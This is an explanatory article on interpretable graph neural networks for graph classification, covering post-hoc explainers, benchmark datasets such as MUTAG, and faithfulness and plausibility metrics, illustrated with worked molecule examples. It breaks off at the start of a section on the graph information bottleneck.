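# Interpretable graph neural networks: explaining graph classifiers through subgraphs, node pooling and prototypes

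## What is a graph classifier, and what would it mean to explain one?

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them, and a graph classifier is a model that assigns one label to a whole graph. In the usual example, from chemistry, atoms are the nodes, bonds are the edges, and the label records whether the compound causes mutations in bacteria. Many graph classifiers are graph neural networks (GNNs), which compute a vector of numbers for each node by repeatedly combining it with the vectors of neighbouring nodes. An ordinary GNN returns only a label and a probability, so a chemist who sees the label "mutagenic" does not learn which atoms led to it.

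Interpretable graph neural networks try to produce an explanation in the same computation that produces the label. Some predict from a small piece of the graph, some merge similar nodes until the graph is small enough to read, and some compare the graph with typical examples learned in training. The motives for explaining a model are mostly practical. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019), the paper that started the work on explaining GNNs, lists trust in the model, fairness and safety where decisions matter, and finding systematic mistakes before deployment.

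### From a molecule to a single vector

A network receives a graph as two matrices. In the notation of *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a graph with m nodes has an m × m adjacency matrix A, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. It also has an m × d feature matrix X, which holds d numbers about each node. In a molecule, these numbers usually encode the type of atom.

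The GNN then runs several rounds of message passing. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) gave the scheme a general form that covers at least eight earlier models. In each round, every node v receives a message from each neighbour w, and the network adds the messages up:

m_v = Σ M(h_v, h_w, e_vw), summed over the neighbours w of v

It then updates the node's own vector:

new h_v = U(h_v, m_v)

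Here h_v is the current vector of node v, called its embedding; e_vw holds the features of the edge, such as the bond type; and M and U are functions that the network learns. After the last round, a readout function combines the node embeddings into one embedding of the graph, and a classification layer turns that into a probability for each label.

The arithmetic can be shown with four atoms: a nitro group, which is one nitrogen bonded to two oxygens, attached to a single carbon. Each atom has three features, in the order carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, with a 1 for its own type and 0 for the others. In this example, the message is the neighbour's vector and the update is addition, so there are no learned weights.

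| Atom | Neighbours | Start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | nitrogen | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Nitrogen | carbon, both oxygens | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 2) |
| First oxygen | nitrogen | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Second oxygen | nitrogen | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |

The nitrogen, for instance, starts at (0, 1, 0) and receives (1, 0, 0) from the carbon and (0, 0, 1) from each oxygen, which makes (1, 1, 2). A sum readout adds the four vectors in the last column to get (2, 4, 4) for the whole graph. A second round before the readout would change the carbon's vector to (2, 2, 2), which would include information from the two oxygens even though the carbon isn't bonded to them.

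Summation is a common choice because the readout must give the same result whatever the order of the atoms in the file, as *Neural Message Passing with Edge Updates for Predicting Properties of Molecules* (2018) notes. Means and maxima also meet that condition, but they lose more information. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) ranks the three as ways of combining a node's neighbours: a sum can capture the full collection of vectors, a mean captures only the proportions, and a maximum ignores how often a vector occurs. The same ranking holds for the readout. Two separate copies of the four-atom piece have twice the sum of one copy, (4, 8, 8), but the same mean, (0.5, 1, 1), and the same maximum, (1, 1, 2).

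The sum has no entry for any particular atom. If an oxygen is in the middle instead, bonded to the carbon and to two nitrogens, the sum is still (2, 4, 4), although that graph contains no nitro group and makes no chemical sense. A trained network with nonlinear steps can tell the two graphs apart, but it also ends with totals over all nodes. Information from different atoms was already mixed before the sum. Half of the 4 in the oxygen position comes from the nitrogen's vector, so even someone who had kept all four vectors would have to decide whether to credit that half to the nitrogen or the oxygens.

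In each round, a real GNN multiplies by learned weights and applies a nonlinear function, so contributions can't be traced back as they could be if it only used addition. Ying and colleagues give the example of an edge that matters only when another path in the graph closes a cycle with it. The edge's and the path's shares of the credit can't be calculated separately.

### Possible answers for one molecule

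We can enlarge the example to a ring of six carbons with a nitro group on one of them. Leaving out the hydrogens, this molecule has nine atoms and nine bonds. Suppose it is mutagenic because of the nitro group, and a GNN labels it correctly.

A model that predicts from a subgraph would return the same drawing with part of it marked. The marked part is the explanation subgraph. Each atom or bond gets a relevance score from 0 to 1, ideally near 1 on the nitrogen and the two oxygens and near 0 on the ring. A model that merges nodes would return a smaller drawing, the coarsened graph, perhaps with just two nodes, one for the ring and one for the nitro group, joined by an edge. A prototype model would return a different molecule, a known mutagenic compound from the training set with its own nitro group marked, and a number for how closely the new molecule resembles it.

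The marked subgraph shows where the evidence is, but not how the network used it. The two-node graph shows how the network divided up the molecule, but not which cluster determined the label. The similar case resembles an explanation one toxicologist might give another, though the similarity could come from the ring as easily as from the nitro group.

A chemist would probably accept the nitro group in all of these forms, but this is a weaker test than it seems, because the explanation is meant to describe the classifier, which may have reached the right label another way. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works. An explanation is plausible if it matches the chemistry and faithful if it matches what the model used. Researchers usually estimate faithfulness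 by checking whether the prediction stays the same when they keep only the explanation (sufficiency) and whether it changes when they remove the explanation (necessity).

### Explaining a network after training

The early methods explained a GNN without changing it. A post-hoc explainer is a separate procedure that takes a trained network and one of its predictions and looks for the part of the input that led to that prediction. Checking every part is feasible only for tiny graphs, because a graph with M edges has 2^M candidate subgraphs, as Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*. That is 512 for the nine-bond molecule and about a million for one with twenty bonds. The best-known explainers differ mainly in how they avoid checking them all.

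GNNExplainer, by Ying and colleagues, learns a mask that assigns each edge a number between 0 and 1. It adjusts the mask by gradient descent so that the masked graph still yields the network's original prediction while the mask stays small. Formally, it maximises the mutual information between the prediction Y and the explanation subgraph G_S. For a fixed network, this means minimising H(Y | G_S), the uncertainty about the prediction that remains when the network receives only the subgraph. GNNExplainer learns a second mask for node features in the same way, and it optimises both masks from scratch for every graph.

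PGExplainer, by Luo and colleagues, trains one small network on many graphs at once. The network takes the embeddings of the two nodes joined by an edge, and its output determines the probability that the edge belongs to the explanation. Once trained, it can explain a new graph without further optimisation, and Luo and colleagues found it to be up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer.

SubgraphX, by Yuan and colleagues, considers only connected subgraphs, on the grounds that scattered pieces are hard to understand. It removes nodes step by step and chooses which removals to try with Monte Carlo tree search, a sampling method for exploring large trees of options. It scores each candidate subgraph by its Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much it adds to the prediction on average over many combinations of surrounding nodes.

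Yuan and colleagues compared the methods on 50 molecules of about 25 atoms each. SubgraphX took 77.8 seconds per molecule, GNNExplainer 16.2 seconds, and PGExplainer 0.02 seconds after 362 seconds of training. When they removed each method's explanation from the molecule, the predicted probability fell by 0.55 for SubgraphX, 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. The test favours SubgraphX, because its search already scores candidates by a similar drop. Still, the gap is large enough to mean that the faster methods missed much of what the network depended on, and users could not have known this from those methods' output alone.

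### The argument for building the explanation in

Rudin objects to all post-hoc explanation, at least for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that reproduced a model perfectly would be equal to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. If it disagrees with the model in one case out of ten, Rudin concludes that the user can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

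Even if an explanation model's outputs agree with those of the original model, the two may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates the risk of re-arrest in the US justice system. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS scores with a linear model that depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data, so a tool that uses only those could produce the same pattern. Adding an explanation model also means that anyone tracking down a fault has two models to examine.

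Only some of this carries over to graphs. GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX run the GNN itself on altered graphs instead of fitting a second classifier to imitate it, so the point about imperfect imitation applies to them only indirectly. Rudin's criticism of saliency maps, which highlight the influential regions of an image, fits them better. These maps can look essentially the same for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute", because they leave out how the network uses those regions. A marked subgraph also leaves this out, even when the marking happens inside the model, if an ordinary GNN still computes the label from the marked part. Rudin's own example of an interpretable model predicts re-arrest with three rules that use age and the number of past crimes. No GNN is transparent in that sense, so a built-in explanation can offer only less than that.

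A self-explainable GNN is usually defined as one that produces its explanation as part of making the prediction. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, add that the whole system must be trainable end to end by gradient methods. They list "self-interpretable", "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" among the other names for the same idea. Such models are attractive because the explanation comes from the computation itself, so no second procedure has to reconstruct it. But Ji and colleagues warn that having a separate component for "contributions" does not guarantee that the contributions are meaningful. Without explicit constraints, they may encode spurious correlations.

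Researchers disagree about whether attention makes a GNN interpretable. Some GNNs learn a weight for every edge and use it when they combine information from neighbouring nodes. *GNN Explainers 2.0*, a February 2026 tutorial by Khan, Ke and colleagues, gives these graph attention networks as its example of built-in interpretability. Ying and colleagues had objected in 2019 that each edge keeps the same weight for every prediction in the graph, although an edge may matter for one node's label and be irrelevant to another's. This problem is serious when labelling nodes but less so when labelling a whole graph.

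### One prediction or a whole class

The marked nitro group explains one prediction. A class explanation would describe what leads the model to predict "mutagenic" in general, such as "the model predicts mutagenic when a nitro or amino group (NO2 or NH2) is attached to a carbon ring". Khan and colleagues call these two kinds of explanation "local" and "global".

Explaining a whole class is harder than collecting explanations of individual cases. Ying and colleagues proposed picking a reference case near the average embedding of the class, aligning the explanations of other cases to it, and taking something like a median of the aligned graphs. They tried this with ten explanations at a time and described the alignment as the main difficulty, since it is close to finding the largest common subgraph, which is NP-hard. XGNN instead generates new graph patterns that maximise the prediction for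 a class, as described in *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2022). Luo and colleagues object that such a pattern need not occur in any real input. The tutorial by Khan and colleagues covers more recent methods, such as GLGExplainer and GraphTrail, that express a model's behaviour as logical rules over subgraph patterns.

PGExplainer and prototypes both fall somewhere in between. PGExplainer learns from many graphs but explains one graph at a time. With prototypes, the model learns them for a class and then uses them to explain a single prediction.

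A motif is a small pattern of nodes and edges that decides a graph's label, and some classes may not have one. Luo and colleagues could not name a motif for the non-mutagenic molecules, and they left those molecules out of their scoring. A method that always marks a subgraph will mark one in these molecules too, even if they are labelled non-mutagenic only because they contain no harmful group.

### The datasets

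Most of the evidence about these methods comes from a handful of datasets, nearly all of them in TUDataset, a collection of more than 120 graph datasets that Morris, Kriege and colleagues described in 2020. Researchers still use the collection, for example in *Path-Based Gradient Boosting for Graph-Level Prediction* (2026). The sizes below come from the collectors' page at TU Dortmund, except those for BA-2Motifs, which come from Yuan and colleagues.

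| Dataset | Graphs | Average nodes | Average edges | A node is | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 188 | 17.9 | 19.8 | an atom | mutagenic or not |
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 | 30.3 | 30.8 | an atom | mutagenic or not |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 29.9 | 32.3 | an atom | biologically active or not |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 39.1 | 72.8 | a helix, sheet or turn | enzyme or not |
| DD | 1,178 | 284.3 | 715.7 | an amino acid | enzyme or not |
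| ENZYMES | 600 | 32.6 | 62.1 | a helix, sheet or turn | which of six enzyme classes |
| BA-2Motifs | 1,000 | 25.0 | 25.5 | an artificial node | house or cycle |

(Edge counts vary between sources. PyTorch Geometric's *torch geometric.datasets.TUDataset* page gives about 39.6 edges for MUTAG, twice the figure above, which is what one gets by counting each bond once in each direction.)

In PROTEINS and ENZYMES, an edge joins two structural elements that are neighbours along the amino acid chain or close together in space. An explanation subgraph in PROTEINS is therefore a few helices and sheets, and a reader has nothing as familiar as a nitro group to check it against. DD uses the same source as PROTEINS, but its nodes are single amino acids, which makes its graphs about seven times larger.

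Luo and colleagues built BA-2Motifs, by contrast, so that the right answer is known. Each graph starts as a random network from the Barabási–Albert model, a standard recipe for random graphs, and then gets either a five-node "house" or a five-node cycle. The label depends only on which one was added. (Their text gives 800 graphs and their table 1,000; the larger number fits their count of 25,000 nodes.) All nodes have identical features, so a classifier can use only the graph's structure.

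The name MUTAG can refer to two sets of molecules. Yuan and colleagues use it for a set of 188, while Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues use it for a set of 4,337, which its collectors call Mutagenicity. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MUTAG* describes the small set as "a collection of nitroaromatic compounds", tested on the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. If every molecule in the small set has a nitro group and an aromatic ring, the presence of either cannot separate the classes, so the example of a molecule that is mutagenic because of its nitro group suits the large set much better.

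The papers also disagree about which parts of a molecule a correct explanation should highlight. Ying and colleagues count the carbon ring as correct, along with NH2 and NO2. Luo and colleagues observe that rings occur in both classes of the large set, accept only NH2 and NO2, and treat the ring in GNNExplainer's output as a mistake. Yuan and colleagues, working with the small set, count SubgraphX as successful for finding carbon rings. A score for "explanation accuracy" on MUTAG therefore means little unless one knows which molecules were used and which substructures counted as correct.

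*State of the Art and Potentialities of Graph-level Learning* (2023) cites an analysis of 54 common graph datasets by Ivanov and colleagues, who found structurally identical graphs with different labels. No subgraph can explain why two such graphs have different labels. Ivanov and colleagues also considered some of the datasets too small for deep learning.

The classifiers are often mediocre on this data. Using only structure and discrete labels, the GNNs that Morris and colleagues tested reached about 78 per cent accuracy on NCI1, 72 per cent on PROTEINS and 39 per cent on ENZYMES. The best graph kernels, an older technique that measures the similarity between pairs of graphs, reached 85, 76 and 56 per cent. Most explanations of those GNNs' predictions on ENZYMES would therefore be explanations of wrong answers. The results also varied from run to run, with a standard deviation of nearly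 5 points on PROTEINS and about 7 on ENZYMES, so a lead of two or three points on these datasets is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

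## How is the quality of an explanation measured?

Researchers score plausibility and faithfulness separately, and many papers also report how small an explanation is and how much it varies. These numbers don't measure whether the explanation helps anyone, so testing that requires experiments with people.

### Overlap with a known motif

Plausibility needs a known motif, such as the house in BA-2Motifs. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random edge from the motif has a higher relevance score than a random edge from the rest of the graph, with ties counting half:

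AUROC = (pairs in which the motif edge scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

In the nine-bond molecule, suppose the motif is the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds. Pairing each of them with each of the seven other bonds gives 14 pairs. If the motif bonds score 0.9 and 0.6, the carbon–nitrogen bond scores 0.8 and the ring bonds all score less than 0.6, only the pair scoring 0.6 and 0.8 is in the wrong order. The AUROC is therefore 13/14, or about 0.93. Random scores give about 0.5.

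*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also lists the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of marked edges that belong to the motif and the share of the motif's edges that the method marked. Unlike AUROC, F1 requires a cut-off between marked and unmarked edges. But Siemens' *Demystifying GNN Explanations* (2021) warns that AUROC is too optimistic when the motif is a small part of the graph. If a graph has 1,000 edges, five of them in the motif, a method that ranks 45 wrong edges above all five still gets an AUROC of 0.95, even though 90% of its top 50 edges are wrong.

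### Keeping or removing the explanation

Faithfulness measures need only the trained classifier. The two best-known ones compare the probability p of a label on the whole graph with its probability on an altered graph:

Fid+ = p(whole graph) − p(graph without the explanation)

Fid− = p(whole graph) − p(explanation alone)

Researchers average both over many graphs. As Li and colleagues explain, a high Fid+ (fidelity plus) means that the explanation is necessary, and a low Fid− (fidelity minus) means that it is sufficient. The test by which Yuan and colleagues compared SubgraphX with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer was of the Fid+ kind. Amara and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, combined the two into a characterisation score, their harmonic mean. With equal weights it is:

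2 × Fid+ × (1 − Fid−) / (Fid+ + 1 − Fid−)

Some papers count how often the label changes instead of comparing probabilities. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) defines the probability of sufficiency as the percentage of graphs that keep their label when only the explanation remains, and the probability of necessity as the percentage that change label when the explanation is removed.

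Papers name and define fidelity differently, so their figures are comparable only if their formulas match. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) uses Fid+ for the test that keeps the explanation and Fid− for the one that removes it. The survey on trustworthy GNNs defines both by adding or deleting elements one at a time. *GInX-Eval* (2023) uses the absolute difference in the probability of the true label, which may not be the label the classifier predicted.

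Sparsity is the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out:

sparsity = 1 − (edges in the explanation / edges in the graph)

An explanation that marks two of a molecule's nine bonds has a sparsity of 0.78, the fraction of bonds left out. Sparsity matters because a large explanation is almost automatically sufficient, and the whole graph always is. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about studies that measure fidelity by sufficiency alone.

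Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when the graph changes slightly. One can measure the opposite, instability, as the average distance between the relevance scores s before and after such changes:

instability = average of distance(s(G), s(G′)), where G′ is a slightly altered copy of G

A low value is not always good, because GNN predictions can themselves be sensitive to small changes, and an accurate explanation would then have to change too.

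### A molecule with two nitro groups

The same explanation can score very well on one of these measures and very badly on another. Suppose a molecule is a ring of six carbons with two nitro groups, which has twelve bonds, not counting those to hydrogen. A classifier gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.95 if it finds at least one intact nitro group and 0.05 otherwise. The dataset labels the nitrogen–oxygen bonds in both groups as the correct explanation.

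| Marked as the explanation | Fid− | Fid+ | Characterisation score | AUROC | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One nitro group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Both nitro groups | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.67 |
| The whole molecule | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 |

One nitro group alone still scores 0.95, so the explanation in the top row is fully sufficient. Removing that group changes nothing because the other one is still there, so its necessity is zero, as is any harmonic mean that includes necessity. Most chemists would still accept it as a correct explanation of why the molecule is mutagenic, but it is a bad guide to which part to change to make the molecule safe.

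Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* that an explanation has necessity above zero only if it overlaps every minimal part of the graph that guarantees the label. For example, if a classifier answers "yes" whenever a graph contains an edge, then in a graph with several edges, any single edge is a fully sufficient explanation with zero necessity.

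The bottom row of the table is more worrying because marking the whole molecule earns the same fidelity scores as marking the two nitro groups, although it gives the reader no information. Only sparsity and AUROC distinguish the two explanations, and AUROC isn't available for most real datasets.

### When the model doesn't use the motif

Plausibility scores are based on the assumption that an accurate classifier has learned to use the marked motif. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) argue in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that this is often false. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the problems they found.

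A two-class classifier can learn to detect one motif and assign the other label by default. An explainer is then right to leave out the other motif, because the classifier never uses it. This happened with *DT+GNN* (2022), a graph network built from decision trees, which make its rules readable. When trained to tell houses from cycles, it learned to detect only houses and treated cycles as "not houses". Its explanations for the cycle class therefore didn't match the cycles marked as the correct explanation, even though they came directly from its rules.

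Redundant evidence causes a similar problem within a single motif. If part of a house is enough to recognise it, the classifier may use only that part, and a faithful explanation will look incomplete. An explainer can also score well without using the classifier. Faber and colleagues point out that on some benchmarks one can find the marked motif this way, for instance with personalised PageRank. This method takes a random walk that keeps returning to its start and ranks nodes by how often the walk visits them. Amara and colleagues found that it performed best on synthetic benchmarks, while gradient-based methods, which do use the classifier, were better on tasks with complex graph structure.

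Faber and colleagues recommend synthetic data that avoids these traps, and they built three benchmarks, infection, community and saturation. Their criticism also applies to real data. Several earlier papers counted the nitro group (NO2) as the correct explanation in MUTAG, but the DT+GNN paper confirms that every molecule in the dataset contains one.

A high plausibility score can also hide a fault in the classifier. Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, trained a GNN on data in which the type of motif was correlated with the type of graph around it, so the network learned a bias. A good explanation should have exposed the bias, but PGExplainer returned nearly the same motifs as for an unbiased network, which would have counted as a success if judged by AUROC alone.

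Longa and colleagues suggest using such conflicts to check what the classifier has learned. If an explanation has high fidelity and low plausibility, or the reverse, they infer that the classifier has probably learned something other than the expected concept. This works only if the fidelity score is reliable.

### Graphs unlike any in the training set

Cutting bonds out of a molecule often leaves something that isn't a molecule. The classifier wasn't trained on such graphs, so its output may change because the input is unfamiliar, not because evidence is missing. *GInX-Eval* criticizes fidelity scores mainly for this reason.

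Longa and colleagues describe one way this happens. Many GNNs add up node vectors, and a small subgraph has fewer vectors to add, so its embedding is smaller overall. A house in BA-2Motifs has five of the graph's 25 nodes. Even if the classifier needs only the house, a sum over five nodes may be far from any sum that occurred in training, and the prediction may change. They found that the true motif alone often had fairly low fidelity for this reason. Conversely, deleting an irrelevant part can produce a graph unusual enough to change the predicted label, which makes the deleted part look necessary.

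*GInX-Eval* proposes retraining the network on graphs without the supposedly important edges and measuring how informative those edges were. This removes the mismatch, since the network has learned from graphs with those edges removed. But the retrained network isn't the one being explained. If one nitro group's edges were removed from the two-nitro molecule, the retrained network could use the other group.

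*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the original network. Its measure, robust fidelity, deletes random subsets of edges many times and averages the results, so the altered graphs remain closer to real ones. This also changes what the score means. Suppose we mark both nitro groups and delete each nitrogen–oxygen bond with probability 0.3. A given group then breaks 51 per cent of the time, and both break only 26 per cent of the time. With the same explanation and classifier, the average drop in probability is 0.23, compared with 0.90 when we delete everything at once.

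### Faithful under which changes?

Rathee, Funke and colleagues had already argued in *BAGEL* (2022) that no single faithfulness measure suits every dataset. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, made the problem precise by writing the existing measures in a common form:

Suf = average change in the output when the explanation stays fixed and the rest of the graph changes

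Nec = average change in the output when the explanation changes and the rest stays fixed

To specify a measure, one has to choose which changes to allow and how to compare the outputs.

| Measure | Tests for | Change to the graph | Comparison of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | sufficiency | sets all features outside the explanation to zero | divergence between label distributions |
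| Fid− | sufficiency | deletes everything outside | difference in probability |
| Robust Fid− | sufficiency | deletes random edges outside | difference in probability |
| Probability of sufficiency | sufficiency | multiplies elements outside by their relevance scores | same label or not |
| Fid+ | necessity | deletes everything inside | difference in probability |
| Robust Fid+ | necessity | deletes random edges inside | difference in probability |
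| Probability of necessity | necessity | multiplies elements inside by their relevance scores | same label or not |

They then convert the two averages to scores where higher is better, exp(−Suf) and 1 − exp(−Nec), and define faithfulness as their harmonic mean. If the change in output can't exceed 1, the necessity score can't exceed 0.63 and faithfulness can't exceed 0.77, so a faithfulness of 0.6 is closer to the maximum than it looks.

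They first prove that the measures aren't interchangeable. For a suitable network and graph, changing only which alterations are allowed can move a score across its whole range. They also compared three models that predict from an extracted subgraph, using a synthetic dataset called Motif2. When they swapped the rest of each graph for the rest of another graph and also removed some edges, LECI scored 81 for sufficiency, GSAT 78 and CIGA 65. When they only removed edges, GSAT scored 84, LECI 82 and CIGA 73. The gaps between LECI and GSAT are about as large as the variation between runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the change in ranking. Even so, there is good reason to distrust any faithfulness figure published without its settings.

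The second result explains the bottom row of the nitro table. Fid+, robust Fid+ and the probability of necessity don't depend on how many irrelevant edges an explanation contains. Deleting the entire explanation has the same effect with or without those edges, and deleting each edge with a fixed probability removes the important ones equally often either way.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues suggest deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation instead. In the nine-bond molecule with one nitro group, if the explanation is the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, deleting one bond always breaks the group. If the explanation is all nine bonds, deleting one breaks the group only two times in nine. The number of edges to delete has to be based on the average graph size in the dataset, because basing it on the particular graph or explanation would distort the score again. When they enlarged GSAT's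 explanations from the top 30 per cent of edges to the top 90 per cent, robust Fid+ rose slightly, from 18 to 21, while the new measure fell from 54 to 34.

### When a perfectly faithful explanation is useless

Summation allows a GNN to be injective, meaning that it never gives the same embedding to different collections of inputs. The study shows that for such a network, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's label is the whole graph.

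With a sum readout, every node contributes to the total, so removing any node changes the total and, at least slightly, the output probability. An explanation is strictly sufficient only if no change outside it affects the output at all, so it must include the whole graph. This explanation would be the same for any weights the network might have learned, so it contains no information about this particular classifier.

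If tiny changes in the predicted probability are ignored, a much smaller explanation can be faithful enough, and in practice everyone accepts such explanations. A higher faithfulness score is then not always better, and someone has to decide how much faithfulness to give up for a readable explanation.

Models that extract a subgraph and classify only that can in theory avoid the result, because the rest of the graph cannot directly affect the predicted label. In the popular models, however, it often still can. GSAT labelled every graph in the synthetic dataset BaMS correctly, but its faithfulness score was only 35 out of 100. On BBBP, a set of molecules, it reached 79 per cent accuracy and a faithfulness score of 27.

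Azzolin, Longa and colleagues found that restricting the readout to the explanation improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases. Forcing irrelevant edges to a score of exactly zero raised the faithfulness of another model, RAGE, from 33 to 46 on both BaMS and BBBP, without lowering its accuracy. The same change cut GSAT's accuracy on Motif2 from 92 to 53 per cent, probably because exact zeros are hard to train with gradients.

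They also show that plausibility can't replace faithfulness in models meant to work on new kinds of data. A model might extract the right subgraph but still let the rest of the graph influence its answer, so the answer will change when the rest does. Across their experiments, models with more faithful and plausible explanations fitted new data almost as well as familiar data (the correlation with the difference in fit was −0.83).

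Testing for both sufficiency and necessity doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* reports that most faithfulness metrics can fail to detect explanations unrelated to how the model decides.

### A benchmark that favours a simple method

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, wanted an evaluation that a company could run on its own data, without any marked motifs. Besides running time, they use three measures, each with separate versions for edges and node features. The edge versions work as follows:

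- Stability compares repeated explanations of the same input. For two runs, it is 1 − ½‖s₁ − s₂‖, after scaling each list of scores to length 1.
- Effective compactness is the number of edges, deleted from the highest score downwards, that it takes to change the prediction. They stop at 100, since nobody can inspect a longer explanation.
- Pertinence is the share of those deletions at which the explainer's order has lowered the output further than a random order would. A value of 0.5 is roughly what chance gives, although ties count against the explainer.

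Comparing with random deletions is an improvement because a Fid+ score alone can't show whether a model is more faithful to its own explanations than to random subgraphs. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) found popular self-explainable models that seemed more faithful to the random subgraphs. Deleting in random order also produces strange graphs, so some of the distortion from unfamiliar inputs should cancel out.

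Nerini and colleagues tested eight explainers on ten tasks with two types of GNN, producing about two million explanations. They recommend Input×Gradient for most tasks. It multiplies each input value by the output's gradient with respect to that value, which takes a single backward pass through the network. On node classification, it scored 0.94 for feature pertinence and 0.86 for edge pertinence, and took 0.01 seconds. GNNExplainer scored 0.90 and 0.54, and took 0.87 seconds. GraphMask, which learns to identify messages the network doesn't need, scored 0.52 and 0.43, and took 3.36 seconds. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, was about as good as Input×Gradient but roughly a hundred times slower.

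They attribute the result to gradient methods having access to the network's internals, while GNNExplainer relies on random perturbations. That can't be the whole explanation, because GNNExplainer fits its mask by gradient descent through the network.

The recommendation is only weak evidence for graph classifiers, because all ten tasks concern single nodes or edges rather than whole graphs. The benchmark also excludes PGExplainer and SubgraphX, because Nerini and colleagues included only explainers that had an explicit open-source licence, could handle every task, and could score both edges and features. Their own software is proprietary, which makes the benchmark hard to repeat.

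### Testing an explanation on new kinds of graphs

Zhang and colleagues do test whole-graph labels, and they ask something else of an explanation. If it marks the true cause of the label, a network trained to concentrate on the marked part should cope better with unfamiliar graphs. Their procedure starts with an ordinary GNN and an explainer. They find the connected fragment that occurs most often in the explanations and mark every copy of it in the training graphs. Then they train a new GNN with a penalty whenever its output is sensitive to unmarked nodes. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the relative gain on shifted test data:

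EGS = 100% × (accuracy of the guided GNN − accuracy of the ordinary GNN) / accuracy of the ordinary GNN

The accuracy here is balanced, so both classes count equally. The researchers used two synthetic datasets, with triangles and pentagons as motifs, and two sets of molecules. To create shifts, they divided each dataset into four parts by a property such as molecular weight, trained on one part and tested on the others. They trained 11,200 models in total, covering eight explainers, the true motifs and an unguided baseline on four types of GNN.

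Guidance from the true motifs helped in every case in their main results, by between 0.01 and 10.58 per cent. On the mutagenicity data, split into four parts by molecular weight, the gains were 10.35, 5.95, 2.73 and 7.22 per cent. They call this dataset MUTAG, but it has 4,592 molecules and is neither of the two sets that usually go by that name. Most explainers also produced much smaller gains on this data, but Input×Gradient made the new network worse on the lightest and heaviest molecules.

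This doesn't contradict Nerini and colleagues, who measure whether an explanation matches the classifier. If a classifier relies on a coincidence in its training data, a faithful explanation will highlight that coincidence, and training another network to concentrate on it should hurt that network's performance. The explainer would then get a lower EGS score, even though it explained the flawed classifier correctly.

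The score also depends heavily on the steps between the explanation and the new network. On the triangle data, many explainers scored exactly zero because their most common fragment was a path of three nodes. Such paths occur nearly everywhere, so every node was marked and the guided network was identical to the ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues also report, for each part of the data, the best gain among the three possible shifts. The best of three comparisons would be positive more often than not by chance alone, so the small gains are weak evidence that an explainer found anything causal.

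## How do models that predict from an extracted subgraph work?

In these models, an extractor reads the whole graph and gives each edge or node a relevance score from 0 to 1, and a classifier predicts the label from the subgraph that those scores define. Ideally the classifier receives only this subgraph, but in several of the models below it also receives other information.

Most extractors score an edge as PGExplainer does, with a small network, a, that reads the embeddings h of its two nodes:

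p_uv = σ(a(h_u, h_v))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Unlike PGExplainer, a self-explainable model trains the extractor and the classifier together, so the classifier is trained on subgraphs like the ones it classifies.

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, give some evidence that this matters. They trained PGExplainer and GraphMask on mutagenicity data. The explanations were good after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, but then became much worse even as the training loss kept falling. Without marked motifs, a user would have no way of knowing when to stop training.

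The classification loss alone does not penalize an extractor for keeping the whole graph, since a score of 1 on every edge produces an ordinary GNN. Each model therefore adds a restriction, which largely determines what its explanations look like.

### The graph information bottleneck

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition*, took their restriction from information theory. Their graph information bottleneck (GIB) looks for the subgraph G_S that maximises

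I(G_S; Y) − β I(G_S; G)

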